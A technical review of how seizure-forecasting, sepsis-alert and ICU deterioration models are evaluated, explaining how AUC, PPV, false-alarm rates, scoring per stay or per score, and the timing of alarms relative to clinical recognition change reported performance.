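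Acharya and colleagues trained on a patient's first three lead seizures and one or two later ones chosen at random. They tested on everything else after the third lead seizure, which left five to nine lead seizures per patient. Including later seizures in training breaks the time order, since a model could be trained on a seizure from day nine and then tested on one from day six.

Each model produced a risk score every ten seconds from the previous two minutes of EEG. When the score crossed the threshold, a warning came on for 30 minutes. Sensitivity was the share of seizures that began during a warning. Acharya and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1 to 0, plotted sensitivity against time in warning, and measured the area under the curve.

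The median area over all patients and models was about 0.35. To find the chance level, Acharya and colleagues retrained the models on shuffled labels and repeated the test, which gave 0.3 to 0.4. The typical model was therefore no better than chance. They contrast this with the AUCs of about 0.8 or more that such methods reach on selected clips, and they attribute the poor result to the long stretches between seizures, which contain many patterns that resemble the run-up to a seizure.

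### Why 0.35 and 0.8 are on different scales

Both numbers are areas under a curve, but the axes differ. The ROC curve's axes are based on counts of windows, while the other curve plots seizures caught against all the time spent in warning, including correct warnings.

The same false-positive fraction can produce very different amounts of time in warning, depending on whether the flags are scattered or clustered. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of its ten-second decisions, or 18 an hour, scattered at random. When one 30-minute warning ends, the next flag comes about 200 seconds later on average, so the warning is on 90% of the time. Even if the model flags only 0.5% of its decisions, the warning is on 47% of the time. But if all the flags in the 5% case came in a single run of 72 minutes a day, three warnings would cover them, and the warning would be on only about 6% of the time.

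Chance is 0.5 for the ROC curve and should also be 0.5 for the second area, since random warnings catch seizures in proportion to the time they cover. Acharya and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the fixed 30-minute warnings, but that is probably not the whole reason, because random warnings of any fixed length catch seizures in that proportion on average. The comparison with shuffled labels is still fair, since both sets of models went through the same calculation.

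The two scores are on different scales, so the 0.45 difference between them is not a loss of AUC. A score of 0.8 is well above chance on the ROC scale, while 0.35 is at chance on the other. The scores also come from different patients, since Acharya and colleagues cite the online leaderboard of a clip contest as their example of results on selected data.

### The gains from forecasting the signal

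Acharya and colleagues then added two layers to each model. One forecasts the EEG features about 12 minutes ahead, and the classifier uses the forecast instead of the current values. The other computes a revised risk score from the last 15 minutes of scores. The feature forecasts raised the area by 28% on average, and the two layers together raised it by 51%, to a median of about 0.5.

These gains are probably too large, because for each patient and model, Acharya and colleagues reported whichever of 12 variants had the largest area on the test data. The variants were the plain model and five ways of forecasting the features, each with or without the second layer.

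A rough calculation gives the possible size of this effect. The area is an average of one value per seizure, between 0 and 1, that depends on how far the threshold must fall before a warning covers that seizure. For a useless model tested on seven seizures, the standard deviation of that average is about 0.11. The best of 12 independent useless variants would score about 0.18 above their mean, enough to raise 0.35 to 0.53. The real variants share recordings and classifiers, so the effect must be smaller, but it could explain a good part of the gain.

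There is some evidence that the feature forecasts give a real improvement. The plain model did best in only 1 of the 30 combinations of patient and model. If there were no real difference between it and the five kinds of feature forecast, it would do best in about 5 by chance.

Five patients are too few for a firm conclusion, and Acharya and colleagues chose them for having unusually many lead seizures. The researchers expect better results from long-term implants, because hospital conditions are unstable and a patient's seizures may vary more there than at home. But long-term implants record from far fewer places in the brain.

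### The NeuroVista trial

In *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (2013), Cook, O'Brien and colleagues prospectively tested the implanted advisory system with red, white and blue lights. NeuroVista funded the trial, which ran at three centres in Melbourne and enrolled adults who had 2 to 12 disabling seizures a month despite medication.

Patients first kept a seizure diary for three months. After surgery, the device recorded with its lights off until it had captured enough lead seizures to train an algorithm. Engineers then built one for each patient, using 16 of 288 possible features, and checked it on that patient's recordings. If it passed, the lights were switched on, and the researchers assessed the results four months later.

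Of the 15 patients with implants, one had the device removed before training, three had algorithms that failed the check, and one left because a lead was damaged during treatment for an infection. DiLorenzo and colleagues list the results for the other ten.

| Patient | Seizures | Share under red light | Time with red light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% |
| 1 | 7 | 86% | 27% |
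| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% |
| 8 | 36 | 63% | 28% |
| 13 | 26 | 57% | 28% |
| 3 | 58 | 56% | 29% |
| 11 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% |
| Average | 32 | 66% | 23% |

The average across patients, 66%, is far above the roughly 23% of seizures that a red light turned on at random would catch. Pooling all 323 seizures gives only about 53%, because the patients with the most seizures had below-average results.

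To enter this phase, an algorithm needed a sensitivity above 65% on earlier recordings. Six of the ten fell below that level after the lights were turned on. Some decline was to be expected, because any cutoff lets through a few algorithms that scored well by chance. The brain signals also changed over time, and many patients needed a retrained algorithm about every four months.

The two perfect scores are each based on three seizures. For patient 2, a random light would have had about a 3% chance of catching all three. For patient 14, whose light was red only 3% of the time, the chance would have been about one in 37,000.

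The blue light, which signaled low risk, worked in five patients, and four of them had no seizures while it was on. For patient 9, DiLorenzo and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 98%, which matches one seizure in 49 under the blue light. That patient's red light was nearly useless, but the blue light was on 48% of the time.

Red warnings came on 114 minutes before the seizure on average, but the interval ranged from 5 minutes to 16 hours. DiLorenzo and colleagues show a 19-day stretch in which the red light came on eight times and the patient had three seizures, all while the light was red, so at least five of the eight warnings were false. The researchers picked this stretch to illustrate perfect sensitivity, so it may not be typical.

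The trial also showed how much the results depend on the list of seizures used for scoring. Patient 3 had reported seven seizures a month, and the implant recorded 127. Patient 12 had reported five a month but had about one every three months. If the researchers had scored the lights against diaries, many correct warnings for patient 3 would have looked like false alarms. Even with continuous EEG, they had to decide which events to count. The figures in the table cover only seizures that logs or audio recordings confirmed. Including unconfirmed seizures with an equivalent EEG lowers the average sensitivity from 66% to 61%.

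### From 0.011 to 1.25 false alarms an hour

The Boston recordings cover 982 hours, with a seizure every five hours on average, and are stored in separate files of up to four hours. Researchers have used these recordings so often that comparing methods should be easy.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Network for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (Li, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.011 false alarms an hour, one of the lowest published rates. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (Dana and Ahmed) reports a rate more than 100 times as high, and also lists results by Truong and colleagues, Ben Messaoud and Chavez, and Meng and colleagues.

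| Study | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Trained on the test patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 96.6% | 0.011 | Yes |
| Ben Messaoud and Chavez | 82.1% | 0.080 | Yes |
| Truong and colleagues | 81.2% | 0.159 | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues | 84.4% | 0.232 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 0.32 | No |
| Dana and Ahmed | 72.8% | 1.251 | No |

The three studies that trained on the test patient's own recordings have the lowest false-alarm rates. But this easier task can't explain all the differences between studies, because Meng and colleagues' rate for unseen patients is less than a fifth of Dana and Ahmed's.

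The two extreme studies also differ in other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Dana and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8 | 24 |
| Inter-event time | At least 4 hours from any seizure | All other usable time |
| Correct alarm | 5–50 minutes before a seizure | 5–35 minutes before a seizure |
| Smoothing | Average over 5 minutes | 4 of 7 windows, spanning 20 seconds |

The choice of patients seems to matter little. In Dana and Ahmed's table, the eight patients whom Li and colleagues used averaged 1.12 false alarms an hour, not far below the overall rate of 1.25. The smoothing probably matters more, because a brief artefact can fill most of 20 seconds but has much less effect on a five-minute average. The four-hour buffer and the longer warning period probably lower Li and colleagues' rate further. Nobody has run both models under both protocols, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

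The model may account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues list 0.438 false alarms per hour for an older method, a support vector machine, on the same eight patients.

There are also reasons to doubt the figure of 0.011. Li and colleagues report 138 seizures in their eight patients, but Dana and Ahmed scored 51 in the same patients. One patient's rate is 0.017 an hour, or one false alarm in 59 hours. No patient's recording lasted more than 42 hours, so that rate can't come from counting false alarms in a single run, though it could be an average over several runs.

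False-alarm rates vary almost as much between patients within a study as they do between studies. *Enhancing seizure prediction using a DC-SA-EBiLSTM framework with self-attention mechanism* reports rates from zero to 0.907 an hour for 11 patients. Sensitivity was 100% for eight of them, so reporting sensitivity alone would have hidden most of the variation.

### Detection on long recordings

Kartali and colleagues trained a detector on a balanced set of one-second segments from the Boston recordings. On balanced segments from patients not used in training, 88% of its positive calls were correct. On the continuous recordings, only 39% were correct on average, even with smoothing and a threshold tuned for each patient.

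Leaving out difficult patients improves the averages in their table. Across all 23 cases, the detector's average event sensitivity is 69%, with 0.76 false alarms an hour. Without the four cases that some other studies exclude, the averages are 76% and 0.50.

The 2025 seizure detection challenge kept its test recordings secret, so entrants could not tune thresholds on the test patients or leave any of them out. The winner averaged 1.34 false alarms a day, or about 240 over the 4,300 hours of recordings, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 13% if the alarms are independent.

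In September 2026, *EEGAgentBench* tested 29 large language models as seizure-detection agents on Boston recordings lasting from 12 minutes to 4 hours. The models did not see the waveforms. They called signal-processing tools, for example to measure the power in a frequency band, and then listed the times of any seizures.

None of the models combined few misses with few false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised false alarms on 12% of the seizure-free recordings but missed the seizures in 49% of the recordings with seizures. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, missed 29% but raised false alarms on 96% of the seizure-free recordings. Two models never reported a seizure.

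The test set is balanced, with 140 long recordings that contain seizures and 140 that do not. On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about roughly 81% of the recordings in which it either found a seizure or raised a false alarm. If the set had included all 529 seizure-free recordings available before balancing, and the error rates had stayed the same, that share would have been 53%. Unlike most exclusions, however, balancing made the test harder, because it removed the easiest seizure-free recordings first. The error rate on the full set would therefore probably be lower.

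The 12% is a share of recordings, so it does not convert into an hourly rate. A four-hour recording with ten false alarms counts the same as a 12-minute one with a single false alarm. The agents could also examine any part of a recording in any order, including what came after a suspected seizure, which a bedside monitor could not do.

### How much recording is enough

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one a day, the probability of seeing none in 72 hours is e⁻³, or 5%. A test with no false alarms in 72 hours therefore shows only that the true rate is probably below about one a day. Using a probability of 2.5% instead of 5% raises that bound to 1.2 a day. At the 5% level, showing that the rate is below one a week takes 21 days without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one a month takes 90.

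Li and colleagues report no false alarms for five of their eight patients. The recordings lasted 9 to 42 hours per patient, and the four-hour buffers excluded some of that time. Even if every hour counted, 42 hours without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 1.7 a day, and 9 hours without one would be compatible with 8 a day.

Very short tests give even less precise estimates of the false alarm rate. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* reports 0.50 false alarms an hour for a patient whose test lasted two hours, which means one false alarm. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from one every three days to nearly three an hour.

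Sensitivity has the same problem. If a system catches all n seizures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is the nth root of 0.025. The last column of the table shows how long it would take a patient with three seizures a month to have n seizures.

| Seizures, all caught | Lower limit for sensitivity | Time needed at three a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1 month |
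| 5 | 48% | 2 months |
| 10 | 69% | 3 months |
| 20 | 83% | 7 months |
| 50 | 93% | 17 months |

A system that has caught ten out of ten seizures could still miss three in ten future ones. Researchers can get more seizures by pooling patients. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* reports a phase 3 trial of a heart monitor that caught 90.5% of 42 seizures in 17 patients, with an interval from 77.4% to 97.3%. The paper also gives a median sensitivity per patient of 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval looks perfectly precise only because the monitor missed no seizures in 14 of the 17 patients.

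Pooling data across patients doesn't show how well a system will work for any one patient, and seizures recorded during a short hospital stay may not represent the patient's usual ones. Short recordings also miss long seizure cycles, which is one reason *Using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) recurrent neural networks to classify unprocessed EEG* compares models only on the NeuroVista recordings.

In *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast*, a systematic review of 18 studies, the median study had 12 patients, and recordings lasted from less than a week to nine years. All the limits above assume that events and alarms are independent. If most of the false alarms come from one bad night, a test needs enough nights to show how often such nights occur, and counting only the hours will make the result look more certain than it is.

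## Hospital early warning: repeated scores and late alarms

Hospital software that screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes from the electronic record. A patient who stays for four days and gets a score every 15 minutes has 384 scores. Anyone testing the software has to decide whether to count this patient as one case or 384. At three hospitals in the Boston area, the same software had an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counted as one case and 0.62 when each score counted as a case.

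An alarm can also count as a success when the staff already suspect sepsis. Nurses and doctors often suspect it before the patient meets the formal criteria. They order blood tests and antibiotics, the orders go into the record, and the score may rise in response. If the resulting alarm comes before the official onset, it is counted as an early warning.

### First score, highest score or every score

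Suppose the software scores each of two patients every hour. Patient A gets 10, 20 and 60 and then develops sepsis. Patient B gets 30, 10, 10, 40, 10 and 10 and goes home well.

| Scores compared | Patient A | Patient B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of each stay | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Highest of each stay | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Every score | 10, 20, 60 | 30, 10, 10, 40, 10, 10 | 0.67 |

In the last row, A's 60 is higher than all six of B's scores, the 20 is higher than four of them, and the 10 ties with four, so the AUC is (6 + 4 + 2)/18.

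*Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers usually test sepsis models per stay, with data from a set period before onset. Many use the highest score. This makes some sense because an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold, so the highest score determines whether a patient ever triggers one.

But the highest score also depends on how many scores there are. Suppose the scores are random numbers, and each patient with sepsis has m of them while each patient without it has n. If we compare one patient from each group, each of their m + n scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the AUC is m/(m + n). A useless model therefore has an AUC of 0.75 when patients with sepsis have 30 scores and the others have 10, and 0.25 when those numbers are swapped. Real scores change slowly from one to the next, which makes the effect smaller.

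### The same scores counted per stay and per score

The Boston figures come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems builds the model into its electronic records, and it scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The data covered 31,951 stays, including emergency visits, and sepsis occurred in 1,049. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment.

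For the test per stay, Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score at any time for patients without sepsis. For the test per score, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, once an hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results.

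| | Per stay | Per score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay test uses the time of sepsis onset to choose which scores count. If a patient's score crosses the threshold two days before sepsis and then drops, the test doesn't count that false alarm. Patients without sepsis also had little time to produce a high score. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores, while a patient with sepsis could have up to 32 in the eight-hour window. Even if the scores were random, comparing the highest of 32 with the highest of 19 would give an AUC of 0.63.

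Timing also explains some of the gap. Sepsis and high scores were both most common early in the stay, with 72% of sepsis cases in the first 12 hours. This pattern raises an AUC that pools scores from all hours. Tuttle and colleagues' hourly AUCs avoid this effect by comparing patients at the same point in their stays, so 0.62 comes from a stricter test than pooling.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the software for eight hours after each alert, its AUC per score fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts mute the software just as sepsis approaches. However, an hourly AUC is a harsh way to judge muting. If an alert goes off six hours before sepsis, staff have been warned, but a test that treats the muted hours as negative predictions would count five misses.

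In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 stays at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
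| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The AUC per stay is highest where patients had the fewest scores, as expected if long stays give healthy patients more chances of a high score. Wong and colleagues instead attribute the difference to Michigan and Oregon treating more complex patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict. This is probably at least part of the reason, because the AUC per score is also lowest at those two sites.

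The length of the warning period also changes these results. At Michigan, with the same scores and threshold, extending the period from four hours to the rest of the stay raised the PPV per score from 2% to 13% and lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.72.

### Alerts per patient-day and PPV per alert

A patient-day is one patient monitored for 24 hours. The two basic measures of alert burden are:

alerts per patient-day = all alerts / total patient-days of monitoring

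PPV per alert = alerts followed by an event within the warning period / all alerts

Suppose 100 patients stay for four days each, which makes 400 patient-days. The software sends 80 alerts about 20 of the patients. Four of those 20 develop sepsis, and eight of the alerts come within the warning period. The alert rate is 0.2 per patient-day. The PPV is 20% per stay (4 of 20 patients) but only 10% per alert (8 of 80). Staff receive ten alerts for each correct one but 20 for each case of sepsis the software catches, because each case had two correct alerts on average.

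Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that rare events keep PPV low. This applies even more strongly to single scores, since sepsis is rarer in the next four hours than over a whole stay. In Wong and colleagues' study, specificity per score was between 93% and 97%, which at 96 scores a day means about three to seven false flags per patient-day. Muting further alerts for eight hours would allow at most three a day. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

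A model with a high AUC per score can also produce many false alarms. Mohanty, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prediction of Need for Mechanical Ventilation using Cross-Attention*, trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. It scored patients hourly and had an AUC of 0.90. At a sensitivity of 80%, it had a specificity of 85.1% and a PPV of 12%, and it produced 39,639 false positives. With 24 hourly scores a day, a false-positive rate of 14.9% gives about 3.6 false flags per patient-day.

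Some counting rules make the results hard to interpret. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) counts an alert 12 to 24 hours before deterioration as a true positive, but counts a miss only when the model fails to flag the patient in the last 12 hours. Suppose ten patients deteriorate, each with one score in each period, and the model flags four in the early period and misses three in the late one. Its sensitivity would be 4/(4 + 3), or 57%, although it flagged 40% of the patients early and 70% late.

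### Circulatory failure in intensive care

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues counted events and alarms separately in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), a preprint that preceded the 2020 article *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*. They used data from 36,098 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. They considered a patient to be in circulatory failure if blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was at least 2 mmol/L and the patient either had a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or less or was receiving drugs to support the circulation.

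Every five minutes, the model scores the patient's risk of failure in the next eight hours. An alarm for every high score could produce 288 alarms a day for one patient, so the system goes silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. If the patient goes into failure and recovers during that time, the silence ends early so that the system can warn of another episode.

Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm between eight hours and five minutes beforehand. Alarm precision is the share of alarms followed by failure within eight hours. The system predicted 90% of failures and raised an alarm more than two hours ahead for 81.8%. Hyland and colleagues estimate that a doctor who responded to every alarm would check each patient once every two eight-hour shifts, which is about 1.5 alarms per patient per day. Random alarms at that rate would occur in the eight hours before about 39%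 of failures, so 90% is far above chance.

The preprint's abstract gives an AUC of 0.94 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.63, but these were calculated on different things. The AUC is for single time points, taken every five minutes, and the 0.63 is for alarms and events. For time points, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.467.

Hyland and colleagues also tested a simple decision tree that used only the latest pressure, lactate and drug dose. Scored on time points, it had an AUC of 0.883 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.254. The full model clearly did better than the tree, whereas the Hypotension Prediction Index had done no better than current blood pressure.

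Two features of the data may have made the task easier. The 45,886 episodes of failure came from 11,046 patients, or about four each, and a later episode is probably easier to predict than a first one, as with seizures that occur in clusters. The model's inputs also include how often staff measured lactate and other variables, and a doctor who keeps repeating a lactate test may already be worried about the patient.

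### A system that keeps track of its alerts

In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe ICUGuardian, a group of language-model agents that reviews an intensive-care record every hour. It stores its findings and earlier alerts, and repeats an alert only if the problem worsens or returns. The researchers replayed 317.5 patient-days of stored records in time order and checked whether the system anticipated 61 new treatments, such as ventilation or drugs for low blood pressure. For comparison, they ran the same language model as a single agent without these features.

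| | ICUGuardian | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments anticipated | 48 of 61 (79%) | 25 of 61 (41%) |
| Alerts | 271 | 876 |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| Alerts per treatment anticipated | 5.6 | 35 |

The rate of 0.85 alerts per patient-day covers only one of three monitoring tasks. Adding the alerts for organ failure and for abnormal vital signs or blood tests brings the total to about 2.6 per patient-day. The organ-failure alerts come from only one of the three databases.

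Suppressing repeats can reduce alerts without any language model. For organ failure, a plain threshold rule caught 84.6% of events with 45.3 alerts per event. Adding a 12-hour pause after each alert reduced this to 5.9 alerts per event, but the rule then caught only 69.7% of events. ICUGuardian caught 71.4% with 2.6 alerts per event, roughly matching the paused rule's sensitivity with fewer than half the alerts.

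Three doctors also reviewed 46 of ICUGuardian's alerts, which came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment, and judged the timing appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments. The researchers had paired each alert with a treatment the patient later received, so the review didn't cover alerts that no treatment followed. Nor does it show whether staff had recognised the problem before the alert, since a team may watch a struggling patient for hours before deciding to use a ventilator.

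### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after recognition

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Their data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model scored patients every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6 out of 100.

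Kamran and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as the sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then took the highest score in each stay up to each of three cutoff times.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
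| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from patients who were already being treated for sepsis, so it can't show whether the model predicts anything. In the last row, the model flagged one in five of the patients with sepsis, and its PPV was about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, which is the PPV expected from flagging patients at random.

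An earlier validation of the model had results similar to those in the second row. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives its AUC as 0.63, its sensitivity as 33% and its PPV as 12%. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

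Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after staff had recognised sepsis. This is plausible because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Its AUC also fell to 0.61 when they excluded scores after the first order for fluids, and to 0.53 when they excluded scores after the first blood culture, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis.

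However, the number of scores per patient probably explains part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.62. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for those without it. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, so the second cutoff removed most of their scores, while patients without sepsis kept all of theirs. With these medians, random scores would have an AUC of 0.76 in the first row and 0.05 in the second. The effect on real scores is smaller, but any model would lose some AUC this way.

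Kamran and colleagues partly addressed this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Neither model beat chance before the first order. More than half of Epic's drop at this step may therefore come from using earlier and less data, and the rest from losing the clues in doctors' orders.

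### When the official onset is late

An alarm raised hours before the official onset of sepsis may still come after a good doctor would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use to mark onset. An alarm four hours before that onset would come three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

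Version 2 of Epic's model did much better than version 1 on this point. When Wong and colleagues moved the onset earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC per stay fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. In the cases the model detected, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the order, depending on the site.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The alerts were live, so some may have prompted the orders that then counted as recognition, or even the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, and that version 1 had already been sending alerts. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable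 then, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

The first order is only a rough sign of when staff recognised the illness. A nurse may be worried an hour before anyone orders a test, and a doctor may order a lactate test as routine. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends validated rules or a structured clinical review to judge when the illness became recognisable. An evaluator can then sort the alarms by whether they came before, around or after that time.

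Suppose two systems each raise an alarm for 85 of 100 patients with sepsis. The first raises 60 alarms before onset, 10 around it and 15 after it, while the second raises 15 before, 10 around and 60 after. A test that counts any alarm during the stay gives both systems a sensitivity of 85%, but the first warns of four times as many cases in advance.

Reviewers often can't name the exact time an illness became recognisable, so *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* uses an interval. If the interval runs from two to five in the afternoon, an alarm at one o'clock came before the illness was recognisable and an alarm at six came after, but an alarm at three could be either. The paper also warns that the time of the first alarm depends on the threshold. A developer can make alarms earlier by lowering the threshold, so false alarms have to be counted at the same threshold used to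 time the alarms.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in monitors that check a language model's output for repetitive loops. Monitors with nearly equal AUCs differed more than threefold in the share of text they flagged just before a loop. A rule that triggers only when the output reaches its maximum length had an almost perfect AUC, although it can never give an early warning.

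## What a false-alarm rate leaves out

A false-alarm rate counts every false alarm equally, whether it wakes a family at night or triggers an electrical pulse that the patient never feels. It also doesn't show whether staff had time to respond, or whether the patient was at higher risk when the alarm sounded. Two systems with the same false-alarm rate and event sensitivity can therefore differ in usefulness, just as two models with the same AUC can.

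### What patients and clinicians would accept

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after the alarm. If an implanted stimulator responds with a brief, harmless pulse, many false alarms a day may be acceptable. A false alarm that keeps a patient at home can make them miss a day's work, and one that calls a nurse takes time from other patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, a 2026 review that also covers human epilepsy, suggests that hospitals may accept more false alarms in return for higher sensitivity, because staff can use the warning to prepare.

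Most of the evidence on how many false alarms patients will accept concerns devices that detect seizures. *Users´ perspectives and preferences on using wearables in epilepsy* (Hadady, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 30 studies of what users want from such devices and their experiences with them. Patients expected a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the false-alarm rates they would accept ranged from one or two a week to one or two a month. Seizure-prediction researchers have often used a limit of 0.15 an hour, or 25 a week. Even 0.011 an hour, one of the lowest rates published for the Boston recordings, is nearly two a week.

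In early 2021 the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity, surveyed people online about seizure forecasting. Grzeskowiak and Dumanis (2021), in *Seizure Forecasting*, report answers from 418 people with epilepsy and 234 caregivers. If the tool forecast a high risk and no seizure came, 65% said they would be likely or very likely to keep using it, compared with 52% if a seizure came when the forecast risk was low. The charity recruited through its own newsletter and social media, so the respondents may have been keener on such tools than most patients. Both questions described a single error, and some respondents added that they would give up after repeated ones.

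*A Patient Perspective on Seizure Detection and Forecasting* (Moss, Moss and colleagues, 2022) records an interview with one family. The 17-year-old son has a seizure about every two weeks, and each one needs emergency medication. His sister says a device that missed 5% of his seizures would not help, because the family could not rely on it alone. At his rate, 5% is about one seizure a year. He would not want a warning more than two hours ahead, because he would lie awake dreading the seizure. For him, even a correct alarm can do some harm.

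Clinicians tend to state their limits as a PPV or a number of alerts. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be correct. *Short-term prediction of COPD exacerbations based on wearable vital sign monitoring*, a study of warnings for people with chronic lung disease, cites earlier work in which staff accepted about five to ten alerts per patient per year, and it aims for six. These patients have one or two flare-ups a year, so if each flare-up gets one alert, at most a third of the six alerts could be correct.

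Regulators have had no agreed standard either. According to *Seizure forecasting: Where do we stand?*, they were not used to assessing a device that only warns, and unanswered questions about what would count as success delayed further trials for several years after the NeuroVista trial.

### Putting misses and false alarms on one scale

A simple way to combine the two kinds of error is to give each a cost:

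expected cost per day = cost of a miss × events per day × (1 − event sensitivity) + cost of a false alarm × false alarms per day

Suppose a patient has three seizures a month, or 0.1 a day. System A warns of 90% of them and raises two false alarms a day. System B warns of 60% and raises one every two days. The table shows the daily harm from each system, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Cost of a missed seizure | System A | System B | No system |
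|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 false alarms | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 false alarms | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 false alarms | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

Systems A and B are equally good if a missed seizure is as bad as 50 false alarms. If it is as bad as 100, System A is better. If it is as bad as 20, System B is better, and System A is slightly worse than having no system, even though it catches nine seizures in ten. The break-even point also depends on how often the patient has seizures. With one seizure a day, it drops from 50 false alarms to 5.

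Few people could say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more seizure, but researchers can infer it from their choices. *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices* describes an experiment in which parents chose between hypothetical detectors, ranging from one with 50% sensitivity and 100% PPV to one with 100% sensitivity and 17% PPV. For a child with one seizure a day, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 33% PPV would give about 13 false alarms a week, while the one with 100% sensitivity and 17% PPV would give about 34. A parent who prefers the second detector accepts 21 more false alarms a week to catch 0.7 more seizures, and so would accept at least 30 false alarms to catch one more seizure.

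Ratigan and colleagues also cite economic estimates that missing a patient's deterioration in hospital costs 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. If an alarm always prevents that cost, it is worth raising when the chance of deterioration is above 4.8% (1 in 21) for the lower estimate or 2.4% (1 in 41) for the higher one. But at a risk of 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms would be false, and staff might stop answering them. Hadady and colleagues found that some adolescents with a seizure-detecting watch began to ignore its alarms. The calculation leaves out this effect because it assigns every false alarm the same cost.

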